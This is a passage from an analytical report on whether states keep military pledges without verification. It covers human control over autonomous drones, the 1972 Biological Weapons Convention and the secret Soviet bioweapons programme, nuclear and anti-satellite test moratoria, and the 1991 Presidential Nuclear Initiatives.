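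None of this proves that China would let software choose human targets. Advertisements exaggerate, and seeing a weapon in a parade does not reveal its settings. The programmes are also consistent with China's 2018 proposal, which left states free to develop such weapons.

The war in Ukraine provides better evidence because both sides use their drones every day. By October 2026, drones accounted for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times. The most common form of autonomy in the war is terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone towards a target and marks it on the screen, and software steers the last few hundred metres or more, where jamming often breaks the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of each range,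 a unit with the software would need about a fifth as many drones to hit the same number of targets. That July, the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, paid for by the Pentagon.

Ukraine has also begun to use small drone swarms. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones. People chose the target, and the drones coordinated when each would strike.

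Russia may have gone further. In June 2025, six months after Moscow called human control an important constraint, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone called the V2U that can find and select targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy and is hard to verify. Investigators can find a powerful AI chip in a drone's wreckage, but they can't tell from it whether the crew had told the drone what to attack. Russia could also argue that it controlled a V2U if it had confined the drone to a particular area and type of target.

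### Whether flexible wording makes a pledge empty

Critics of the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" can point out that almost no conduct would clearly violate it. The Pentagon decides what is appropriate, applies the standard to its own weapons and keeps the results from the public. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) concluded that the revised directive had similar shortcomings to the 2012 version. Russia's position is even harder to violate because each state would choose its own form of control. Since either country could always claim to have kept its promise, the promise gives its rivals no reason to change their plans.

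Critics of such pledges usually argue that states abandon strict rules when they go to war. In a protocol signed in London in 1936, the major naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink most merchant ships without first putting the crew in a safe place. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to attack. Germany relaxed its compliance in stages during the first months of the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A rule that every drone must wait for a person's approval could fail for the same reason once the enemy jams the radio link. The American directive has a better chance of lasting, because a commander can still limit the time, area and type of target when the link is jammed.

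The directive would exclude a swarm with no time limit, or one that nobody had tested. These restrictions come from the specific requirements that accompany the flexible term "appropriate", not from the term itself.

The war in Ukraine gives only limited support to the argument for flexibility, because most of the evidence there concerns terminal guidance, which takes over after a pilot has chosen the target. The pilot can satisfy a strict requirement for a human in the loop before losing the link to the drone, and the army still gets much of the benefit of autonomy. The requirement becomes a serious constraint only when armies want drones to find their own targets in areas a pilot cannot see. Hegseth took a broader lesson from the war, that an army needs a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. A government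 that values adaptation this highly will be reluctant to accept any fixed rule.

The failure of a strict rule is also easier to see. Everyone knew that the submarine rule had collapsed because submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning. The Pentagon, by contrast, could gradually lower the level of human judgement it considers appropriate without changing its directive, and a rival might not notice. The Senate committee's draft would partly remedy this by requiring weapons to record how they selected their targets. Congress could then check whether people's role was shrinking, though a foreign government would still have to trust what Congress said.

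## The US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the Soviet response

Most pledges about military AI are too recent for anyone to know whether governments will keep them, but older arms-control promises have had time to succeed or fail. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. In 1972 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union and other states that banned these weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union broke the treaty from the start, while the United States kept its promise with one known lapse.

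### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons that "either kill or incapacitate", limited future research to defence, and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of its stocks. He also backed a British draft treaty banning the weapons.

Nixon kept the United States' chemical weapons. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* records that he promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, but wanted to be able to retaliate with them. The promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam.

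In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said his decisions followed a National Security Council meeting the week before. According to Bidgood and Revill, the decisions drew on advice from the president's scientific advisers, who had found that biological agents acted slowly, had unpredictable effects and stored poorly. These weapons added little deterrence for a country with a large nuclear arsenal, and many military officers disliked them.

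Field trials, however, had convinced the US Army that a large-scale biological attack could work, which gave Washington a reason to worry about who else might acquire the weapons. The CIA had warned in 1964 that even many less developed countries faced few obstacles to building some biological or chemical weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon wanted to discourage such countries by implying, misleadingly, that germs had little military value. If so, the United States had a selfish reason to give up its biological weapons and to do so publicly.

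Nixon was also under pressure over Vietnam. The Soviet Union called the American use of chemicals there "a crime against humanity", and a petition with 5,000 signatures demanded an end to herbicide use. Renouncing biological weapons let Nixon offer his critics something without giving up the chemicals most of them objected to. He was privately dismissive of the treaty that followed and left the renunciation out of his memoirs. A rival would have found little sign of moral conviction, but could have seen that the promise suited American interests.

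### How the United States tried to prove it

The United States began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities in July 1971, twenty months after the announcement. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), American and foreign journalists watched the disposal. The government also published more of its research. In an early example of demonstrative verification, it let the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three other Soviet officials visit former weapons facilities in August 1972, as they were being converted into cancer laboratories.

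Petrovsky complained to reporters of the visit's "superficiality". Nicholas Wade, who covered the visit for the journal *Science*, noted that the conversion had hardly begun and the building was much as the army had left it. Even if the cancer laboratory had been finished, Petrovsky could have learned from it only that weapons work had stopped in that building.

To use invented numbers, suppose a Soviet general thought there was a 30% chance that the United States had really stopped. Suppose he was also sure that an honest United States would open its old laboratories to visitors, and 90% sure that a dishonest one would do the same after moving the work elsewhere. A visit would then raise his estimate only to about 32%. To change his mind, the Americans would have had to show him something that a cheating state could not easily have arranged.

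Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, criticises the Pentagon for carelessly releasing technical details of its biological munitions in 1962 and 1972, which the Soviet Union apparently copied. A state that wants to show it has given up a weapon has to be careful not to reveal to its rival how to build one.

### A treaty without inspections

The Soviet Union had long insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together. In August 1970 American diplomats noticed signs that this position might change, and by the end of March 1971 Moscow had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The two superpowers then took over most of the negotiation and released identical draft treaties on 5 August 1971.

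Their text became the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons. But Leitenberg points out that the superpowers had removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

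Nixon's renunciation helped produce the treaty, since the United States had already given up what the treaty would ban. It may also have made Washington less demanding, because a government that has already disarmed can see a weak treaty as a gain for which it gives up nothing. Bidgood and Revill add that both superpowers seem to have used the talks as a step toward negotiations on nuclear weapons, which mattered more to them.

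Inspections would have been difficult in any case. Smithson explains in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that the laboratories and fermenters that could serve a weapons programme also make medicines, dairy products and alcohol. The buildings have few distinctive features visible by satellite, and even inside them it is hard to tell peaceful from military work. Many governments have therefore concluded that nobody can monitor compliance with the Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added on-site visits.

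Smithson disagrees with this pessimism. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons, even though it had worked hard to hide them and the programme employed only about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians. But Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept inspectors with unusual powers. No great power has agreed to similar inspections of its own military laboratories.

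### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was stagnating. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in it, claimed that the military command had considered closing it because nuclear weapons seemed far more useful. Nixon's advisers reached much the same conclusion about the two kinds of weapon.

Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov helped to save the programme. Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good connections in the Communist Party, wanted money for modern genetics, which the Soviet state had suppressed for decades. He reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. Smirnov had run the military's biological work since the 1950s and wanted to keep it going. The leadership approved a massive expansion in 1971, at the very end of the year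 according to Leitenberg. Soviet diplomats had already agreed on the text of the Convention with the Americans, and the Soviet Union signed it a little over three months later.

In 1969 the CIA described the Soviet military as sceptical of biological weapons. Smithson considers that assessment badly wrong. But if Domaradskij was right, it may have been partly correct when it was made and out of date within two years.

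The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, according to Smithson. About 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made medicines and veterinary products. Another 15,000 worked under a directorate of the defence ministry, and about 10,000 developed weapons against crops and livestock. Smithson's figures come partly from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director. US agencies thought that Alibek exaggerated how much the programme produced, but Western visitors later found enormous production capacity. Leitenberg also counts 40 to 50 facilities and estimates that the reserve factories could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

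In April 1979 an accident exposed part of the programme. About 100 grams of dried anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk because nobody had replaced a filter, and at least 64 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet informants, including a doctor who had spoken to colleagues treating the victims. The victims' symptoms did not fit anthrax caught from food or through a cut in the skin.

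The outbreak gave Washington good reason to suspect the Soviet Union, but it revealed little about the dozens of other facilities. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the discovery of the programme's full size to the defections of senior scientists in 1989 and 1992. The Convention had been in force for 14 years by the first defection. If outsiders had, for example, a 5% chance each year of uncovering such a programme, it would have about an even chance of staying hidden for 14 years.

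The programme continued for some time after its discovery. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. As early as November 1986, Soviet officials had discussed destroying the stocks while keeping the rest of the programme. Had they done so, visitors could have found no stocks even though the country was still able to produce more.

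In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme that continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers responsible, but they kept their jobs. That September, Russia agreed to open its military biological laboratories to the United States and Britain. Talks on how to do this collapsed in 1996, and the three main laboratories had still not been opened when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that the Soviet programme was offensive.

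### Whether Moscow believed Washington

Soviet weapons scientists had to attend KGB briefings, where they were told that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that their own country had to keep up. Some of them considered this a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks that military scientists and planners may have believed it, but he is confident that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the truth because they could read the original reports. Soviet intelligence apparently never located an American programme after 1971.

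The intelligence chiefs had little reason to correct the mistake. Zilinskas writes that Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals win money for new weapons. A rival's leaders may therefore never hear the best evidence that a pledge is genuine, because the officials who have that evidence benefit from withholding it.

Zilinskas infers that Smirnov probably told doubtful colleagues that the Americans had moved their weapons work to private companies and universities, but the records of the decision remain secret. In 1970 an American military journal published an article on "ethnic weapons", imagined diseases that would harm only certain populations, which may have helped Smirnov's case. Such an article would almost always have had official approval in the Soviet Union, so Soviet officers could easily have assumed that this one did too.

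Sergei Rogov, who directed a Russian institute for the study of the United States, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances "regardless of what the US did to 'prove it'". This is plausible, since officers could easily explain away a converted laboratory. But Rogov was a civilian scholar recalling the views of others long afterwards. The Americans also never tested his claim properly. Soviet leaders approved the expansion less than six months after the Americans began destroying their stocks, and Petrovsky did not visit until the following summer. Better evidence might also have failed, but it could have influenced the decision only if it had arrived beforehand.

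The United States also undermined its own message. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army had fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme, which Nixon had just renounced. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the reports stopped by the middle of that year.

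Historians are unsure how much harm the deception did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme. It may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of their book. In 2014, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision. He relied on interviews with former officials and scientists, and on Central Committee papers that never mention the deception. The interviews are useful evidence, but we can infer little from the omission because the papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least 14 years after the decision.

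The deception was probably not decisive. Ovchinnikov wanted to rebuild Soviet genetics and Smirnov wanted to preserve his programme, and both would have had these motives even if every Soviet officer had trusted Nixon. The Soviet government also worried about a war with China, and many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed believed China was the intended target. Better proof from the United States would have weakened only one of the arguments for the expansion.

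### Why one promise held and the other failed

The known American lapse involved toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon extended his renunciation to them in February 1970 and ordered the stocks destroyed. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA employees had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory despite this order. The amount was tiny compared with the Soviet programme, but the case showed that officials can break a pledge without the president's knowledge. The senators were also able to investigate their own country's intelligence agency and publish what they found, which is one advantage of an open political system.

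The United States and the Soviet Union differed in how much they wanted biological weapons and how easily they could hide them. These differences explain the outcome better than the form of the promise does. The United States kept both its unilateral pledge and the Convention, and the Soviet Union had made no comparable unilateral pledge that it could have broken, so this history does not show that unilateral pledges are more reliable than treaties.

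Nixon's other decisions that day support this explanation. He gave up biological weapons, which his advisers thought nearly worthless, but kept the chemical weapons that they considered a useful deterrent. The United States held on to these until an international treaty banned them decades later. The renunciation was sincere, but it was poor evidence that the United States would give up a weapon it valued.

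The promise that a person will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is the pledge of human control most like Nixon's, because leaders would be giving up something that few of them want. Keeping it would be little evidence that the same government would keep a promise to have a person approve every drone attack. Breaches of human control pledges could also be easier to hide than the Soviet programme was. Moscow had to conceal tens of thousands of workers and dozens of sites, whereas a ministry could remove its officers from a decision by changing some software and a few pages of instructions.

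The Soviet case also shows how quickly a state's interest in a weapon can return. In the late 1960s Soviet commanders reportedly considered closing their biological programme, and a promise to do so then might have been sincere. Within a few years the prospect of genetic engineering gave the programme's supporters a new argument. Advances in AI could similarly tempt a government to automate a decision it had been content to leave to people. But new technology does not make a breach inevitable, since the United States led the world in genetic engineering and did not restart its programme.

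## Moratoria on nuclear and anti-satellite tests

Moratoria on nuclear and anti-satellite tests show how much a pledge gains from being easy to check. Governments have several times promised to stop such tests without agreeing to inspections, and their rivals could usually tell whether they had stopped. A nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than the Soviet biological weapons programme was, because it shakes the ground and, in the open air, scatters radioactive dust that other countries can collect. A missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris that radars can track for years.

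### The pause of 1958 to 1961

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists concluded in Geneva that a network of monitoring stations could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. President Dwight Eisenhower welcomed the finding in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) and offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, as long as the Soviet Union did not resume the tests it had suspended that March. Britain joined the offer. The talks opened on 31 October, and the United States stopped testing that day, leaving a series of tests unfinished.

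The Soviet Union had resumed testing in late September and continued for a few days after the talks began. On 7 November, Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that these explosions had freed the United States from its offer, but that it would keep to the pause for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped, and the pause lasted almost three years. Because American instruments had detected the explosions, Eisenhower could expose the Soviet Union publicly, but he was not obliged to retaliate and chose to be patient.

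The three governments had signed nothing, and the American promise had an end date, which Eisenhower extended once, to 31 December 1959. Two days before it expired, he declared in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States was free to test again but would announce any resumption first. He blamed Soviet experts for refusing to discuss seriously how well seismometers could detect underground explosions. The evidence on this was thin. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter explained that the scientists in Geneva had judged how well their network could detect underground tests largely from a single explosion.

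From January 1960 the United States promised only to give notice before resuming nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first nuclear device in the Sahara that February.

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing. The US government had learned of the announcement through intelligence and replied about two hours later, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The first explosion followed on 1 September. The Soviet Union met the standard Eisenhower had set for his own country, since it gave notice, though only about two days. But it had broken its own promise unless French tests counted as Western ones. The Soviet government justified its decision by citing the "threatening attitude" of the United States and its allies in the dispute over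 Berlin, according to Realtime1960s' *Soviets to Resume Nuclear Tests*.

The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in two months. Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. Atmospheric tests took far longer to prepare, and the American series did not begin until April 1962. Eisenhower and Kennedy had also been under pressure to end the moratorium so that the United States could test small battlefield weapons, according to Burr and Montford (2003), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the period.

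### The lesson Washington drew and soon relaxed

In a televised address on 2 March 1962, released by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". His complaint was that the Soviet Union had spent many months secretly preparing its tests while its diplomats negotiated, not that the explosions had gone undetected. He also rejected another pause in which American laboratories stayed ready to test, arguing that in a free society the best scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never take place.

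A promise can therefore be easy to check and still leave the side that keeps it months behind if the other breaks it. A pledge of human control has the same weakness. A state could keep officers in its warning centres while it developed and tested software to replace them. Even a rival that noticed the switch to software on the first day might need months to catch up.

Kennedy's officials at first applied the lesson strictly. After the Soviet tests, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked colleagues whether the United States should stop offering a ban on atmospheric tests without international controls, and reject such a ban if Moscow proposed it. Nobody disagreed, according to *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*.

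They did not keep to this for long. In January 1963 Kennedy postponed underground tests in Nevada during talks with the Soviet Union and Britain. He insisted in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), however, that he would not accept another "indefinite moratorium". In June he promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Two months later the three countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but did not provide for inspections.

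The treaty allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. Allowing them also addressed Kennedy's worry about idle laboratories, since American scientists could continue working on real explosions. In practice, Washington had drawn a narrower lesson than the one Kennedy announced. It would accept a promise without inspections if it could detect a breach with its own instruments and keep its weapons scientists at work.

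### Gorbachev's 19 months

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Ronald Reagan on 10 June 1985 to propose a joint halt to nuclear tests. On 28 July he wrote again that the Soviet Union would stop testing unilaterally. The moratorium began on 6 August, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and was to run until 1 January 1986, or longer if the United States also stopped testing. Gorbachev renewed it in January, May and August 1986 and again in January 1987, as Bidgood and Revill recount.

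The United States never joined the Soviet moratorium and conducted more than 20 tests during its 19 months. The Soviet Union resumed testing after an American test in February 1987.

The main obstacle to a joint halt was that the United States wanted to keep testing, not that a halt would be hard to verify. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors to address concerns about cheating if the United States joined the moratorium. Time reported that the Reagan administration "began listening", because Moscow had refused for 25 years to let foreigners into its most sensitive military sites. But by the end of the month Reagan had concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. In the summer of 1986 the Soviet Union let American seismologists, working with a private environmental group, install instruments near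 its main test site in Kazakhstan. Even so, a State Department spokesman repeated that August that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

### Why Washington called it propaganda

The timing made the Soviet promise look like a small sacrifice. Some American officials believed that Moscow had carried out unusually many tests just before the moratorium. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and were asking the United States to stop before it could catch up.

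The two countries were also at different stages of building new weapons. Since 1981 the United States had been working on a new bomber, a new land-based missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. The Soviet modernisation programme had begun in the 1970s and slowed by 1985. A joint halt would therefore have required the United States to give up much more than the Soviet Union. Some of Reagan's officials suspected that Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the president's planned shield against missiles. They may have been partly right, since a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit noted that limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons.

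The way Gorbachev announced the moratorium added to the suspicion. Reagan received the letter only a day before Soviet television and the news agency TASS made it public, and his staff dismissed the move as a "grandstand call". Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan on Soviet affairs, later explained that when Moscow expected no agreement, it typically told the public and the other government at the same time. He also recalled that many in the administration remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again".

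The Americans behaved similarly. After the letter arrived, they rushed out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, hoping to announce it before Gorbachev made his own announcement. TASS called the invitation a distraction. In *Reply to Gorbachev's Letter of July 28, 1985*, Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, then had to remind Reagan that the United States had publicly rejected the moratorium without answering the letter. A Soviet deputy foreign minister complained of the same thing in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (1985). When President George H. W. Bush announced his nuclear cuts in 1991, he first sent an envoy to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him.

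It is hard to say how much the manner of the announcement mattered. A month of private talks might have spared both sides some embarrassment, but Reagan would still have had his reasons for wanting to test.

The length of the moratorium was better evidence of sincerity than the announcement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Washington at first saw a 20% chance that Gorbachev sincerely wanted to end testing, and was certain that a sincere leader would keep to his pause. A leader who wanted only propaganda, and whose scientists had just finished a series of tests, could easily wait five months. If the chance of his doing so was 90%, five months without a Soviet test would raise Washington's estimate only to about 22%. But he would be less likely to hold off for 19 months while the United States kept testing. If the chance of his doing that was 30%, the estimate would rise to about 45%.

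There are signs that the renewals became politically difficult for Gorbachev. FBIS Trends (1986), a US government analysis of Soviet media, observed that August that he seemed concerned to reassure his own public and military that the policy would not endanger them. The political scientist Alan Collins, quoted by Bidgood and Revill, argues that Soviet persistence began to reduce Western distrust.

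### Talks instead of a joint halt

American and Soviet testing experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and formal negotiations followed. In January 1988 each side visited the other's test site. Later that year, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each measured a nuclear explosion on the other's territory. In 1990 the two countries ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. The threshold treaty limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Michael Krepon writes in *The return of nuclear testing?* on Arms Control Wonk that it had stalled in the US Senate during arguments over Soviet cheating.

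Bidgood and Revill credit the moratorium with reviving the subject of test limits and laying the groundwork for these steps. But the result was closer to what Reagan wanted than to what Gorbachev had proposed. Reagan had suggested exchanging visits to test sites in 1984, and his administration's priority was better verification of the two old treaties. Gorbachev had wanted to end testing altogether, but the treaties still allowed large explosions.

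### The nuclear test pause in 2026

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and 188 states have signed it. It is not in force because nine states that must ratify it have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, but promised not to test as long as the United States didn't, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. The pause therefore still depends on national promises, although the treaty's monitoring network is more than 90% complete.

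Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) in November that the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT anywhere in the world. That is about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb and half the size its designers aimed to detect. He expects its sensitivity to improve, but it will never detect explosions with yields close to zero. The treaty provides for inspections of suspected sites to settle doubts about such explosions, but these cannot begin until the treaty is in force. About 250 experts were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia when he spoke.

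The current dispute is about explosions too small for the monitoring network to identify. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denies. Daryl Kimball calls the seismic data inconclusive in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

A state can also muffle a larger test by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which is called decoupling. In a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome, this weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold, enough to make a 5,000-ton explosion look like one of about 70 tons. The state would, however, have to dig the cavity without anyone noticing. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States has imitated such a test with conventional explosives in a tunnel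 to get better at detecting real ones.

In late 2025 President Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people thought he meant missile tests. In October 2026 Kimball still described this as a threat, and said that no state was openly violating the test ban.

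The United States has a selfish reason not to carry out the threat. It has conducted more than half of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history, so it has the most data. Experts interviewed in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said in November 2026 that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, and that Russia would respond to any American test. An accusation about an explosion too small to confirm could therefore end a pause that has so far prevented large, easily detected tests.

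### The American pledge on anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile, and the crew of the International Space Station took shelter from the debris. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from the Earth's surface or an aircraft to their target.

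The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). The description is fair because many countries and companies track objects in orbit. China's 2007 test created more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue*.

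The United States gave up little by keeping its pledge. It had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, and the pledge made explicit a policy that had been implicit since then, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). A state might also stop willingly because the tests bring little strategic or military benefit, according to the title of the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. The pledge still allows the United States to keep its anti-satellite missiles, to fire one close to a satellite without hitting it, and to use them in a war.

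In December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41, which called on all states to make the same commitment. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023). Only four countries have ever destroyed a satellite in such a test. The United States has joined the pledge, but China, India and Russia have not. The other 36 states that joined had never destroyed a satellite this way.

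The pledge may still have helped to make such tests less acceptable. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, expected it to open new ways of promoting norms in space. Sarah Erickson writes in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study that 54 companies have endorsed the pledge and that Italy proposed in 2025 to consider making it legally binding. But she notes that its supporters have put it to the General Assembly only once, whereas Russia has brought its own space pledge there every year since 2014.

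Reagan complained in 1985 that Moscow wanted to stop testing just after finishing its own tests. Russia and China could make the same complaint about the American pledge, but their case would be weaker because by 2022 all four countries had shown that they could hit a satellite, so none needed a test to catch up. Moscow and Beijing object more to the pledge's failure to cover the placing of weapons in space, where they fear American superiority. They have long wanted a treaty against it. In October 2026 Russia proposed that all UN members accept legal obligations not to place weapons of any kind in space, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026).

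| | American pledge | Russian pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | No destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles | Not to be the first to place weapons in space |
| Evidence of a breach | Debris that many countries can track | A satellite whose purpose may be unclear |
| Still allowed | Owning the missiles; weapons in orbit | Testing missiles from the ground against satellites |

Each country has offered to give up something it can do without and kept the options it prefers. Russia's promise is also much harder to verify, because a satellite that can approach another to inspect or repair it can also ram it.

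In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States has weapons in orbit to protect its forces, according to Arab News' *Pakistan calls for legally binding treaty to prevent arms race*. This did not break the American pledge, which has never covered such weapons. But Russia can now argue that its promise not to be the first to put weapons in space no longer restrains it. In October, Russia and Belarus criticised Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence that would include interceptors in space, according to Fakti.bg's *Missile race! Russia and Belarus reject weapons in space*.

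The United States has never written its restraint on anti-satellite missile tests into law, as the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* pointed out in October, so a president could abandon it with an announcement. There is little reason to do so for now. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) reports that by early December senior US defence officials were acknowledging a new phase of military rivalry in orbit, where the pledge does not apply and weapons are much harder to recognise.

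## The reciprocal nuclear cuts of 1991 and 1992

In the autumn of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised, without a treaty, to give up thousands of tactical nuclear weapons. These are short-range weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea, such as artillery shells, mines and depth charges. They are small enough to keep in an ordinary-looking bunker, so neither side could check the other's promise as easily as it could detect a nuclear test. Both still made very large cuts. These promises and a second round in January 1992 are called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

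### From the coup to the speech

Hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea on 18 August 1991 and tried to take power in Moscow the next day. The coup collapsed on 21 August, but while it lasted the US government did not know who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* reports that American intelligence noticed "anomalies" involving the Soviet missile forces. Tactical weapons were especially worrying because they were widely scattered and easy to move, and several Soviet republics that held them seemed about to become independent. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, report that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition movement with an armed wing, tried and failed to seize nuclear weapons in the early 1990s.

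Some of the fear was exaggerated. Corin notes that the Soviet military shared it and by early 1991 had already moved its tactical weapons out of every republic except Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

President George H. W. Bush asked his advisers for proposals in early September and announced the resulting cuts on television on 27 September. He wanted to avoid long negotiations because the Soviet government might not last through them. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range weapons, had taken most of a decade to negotiate before he and Gorbachev signed it that July.

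That morning James Collins, the senior American diplomat in Moscow, briefed Gorbachev on the plan. Bush then telephoned to ask for his reaction. Bidgood and Revill think this personal approach may have helped, although they cannot separate its effect from that of good relations. Bush gave Gorbachev only hours' notice, less than the day's warning Gorbachev had given Reagan of his test moratorium in 1985. But the call allowed Gorbachev to approve in advance what Bush would say about the likely Soviet response.

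### What each side promised and asked for

| Weapons | Bush's promise | Bush's request to Moscow | Gorbachev's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical weapons | Destroy all of them | Do the same | Destroy artillery shells, missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads and destroy some |
| Naval tactical weapons | Remove them from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many | Do the same | Do the same, destroying "some" |
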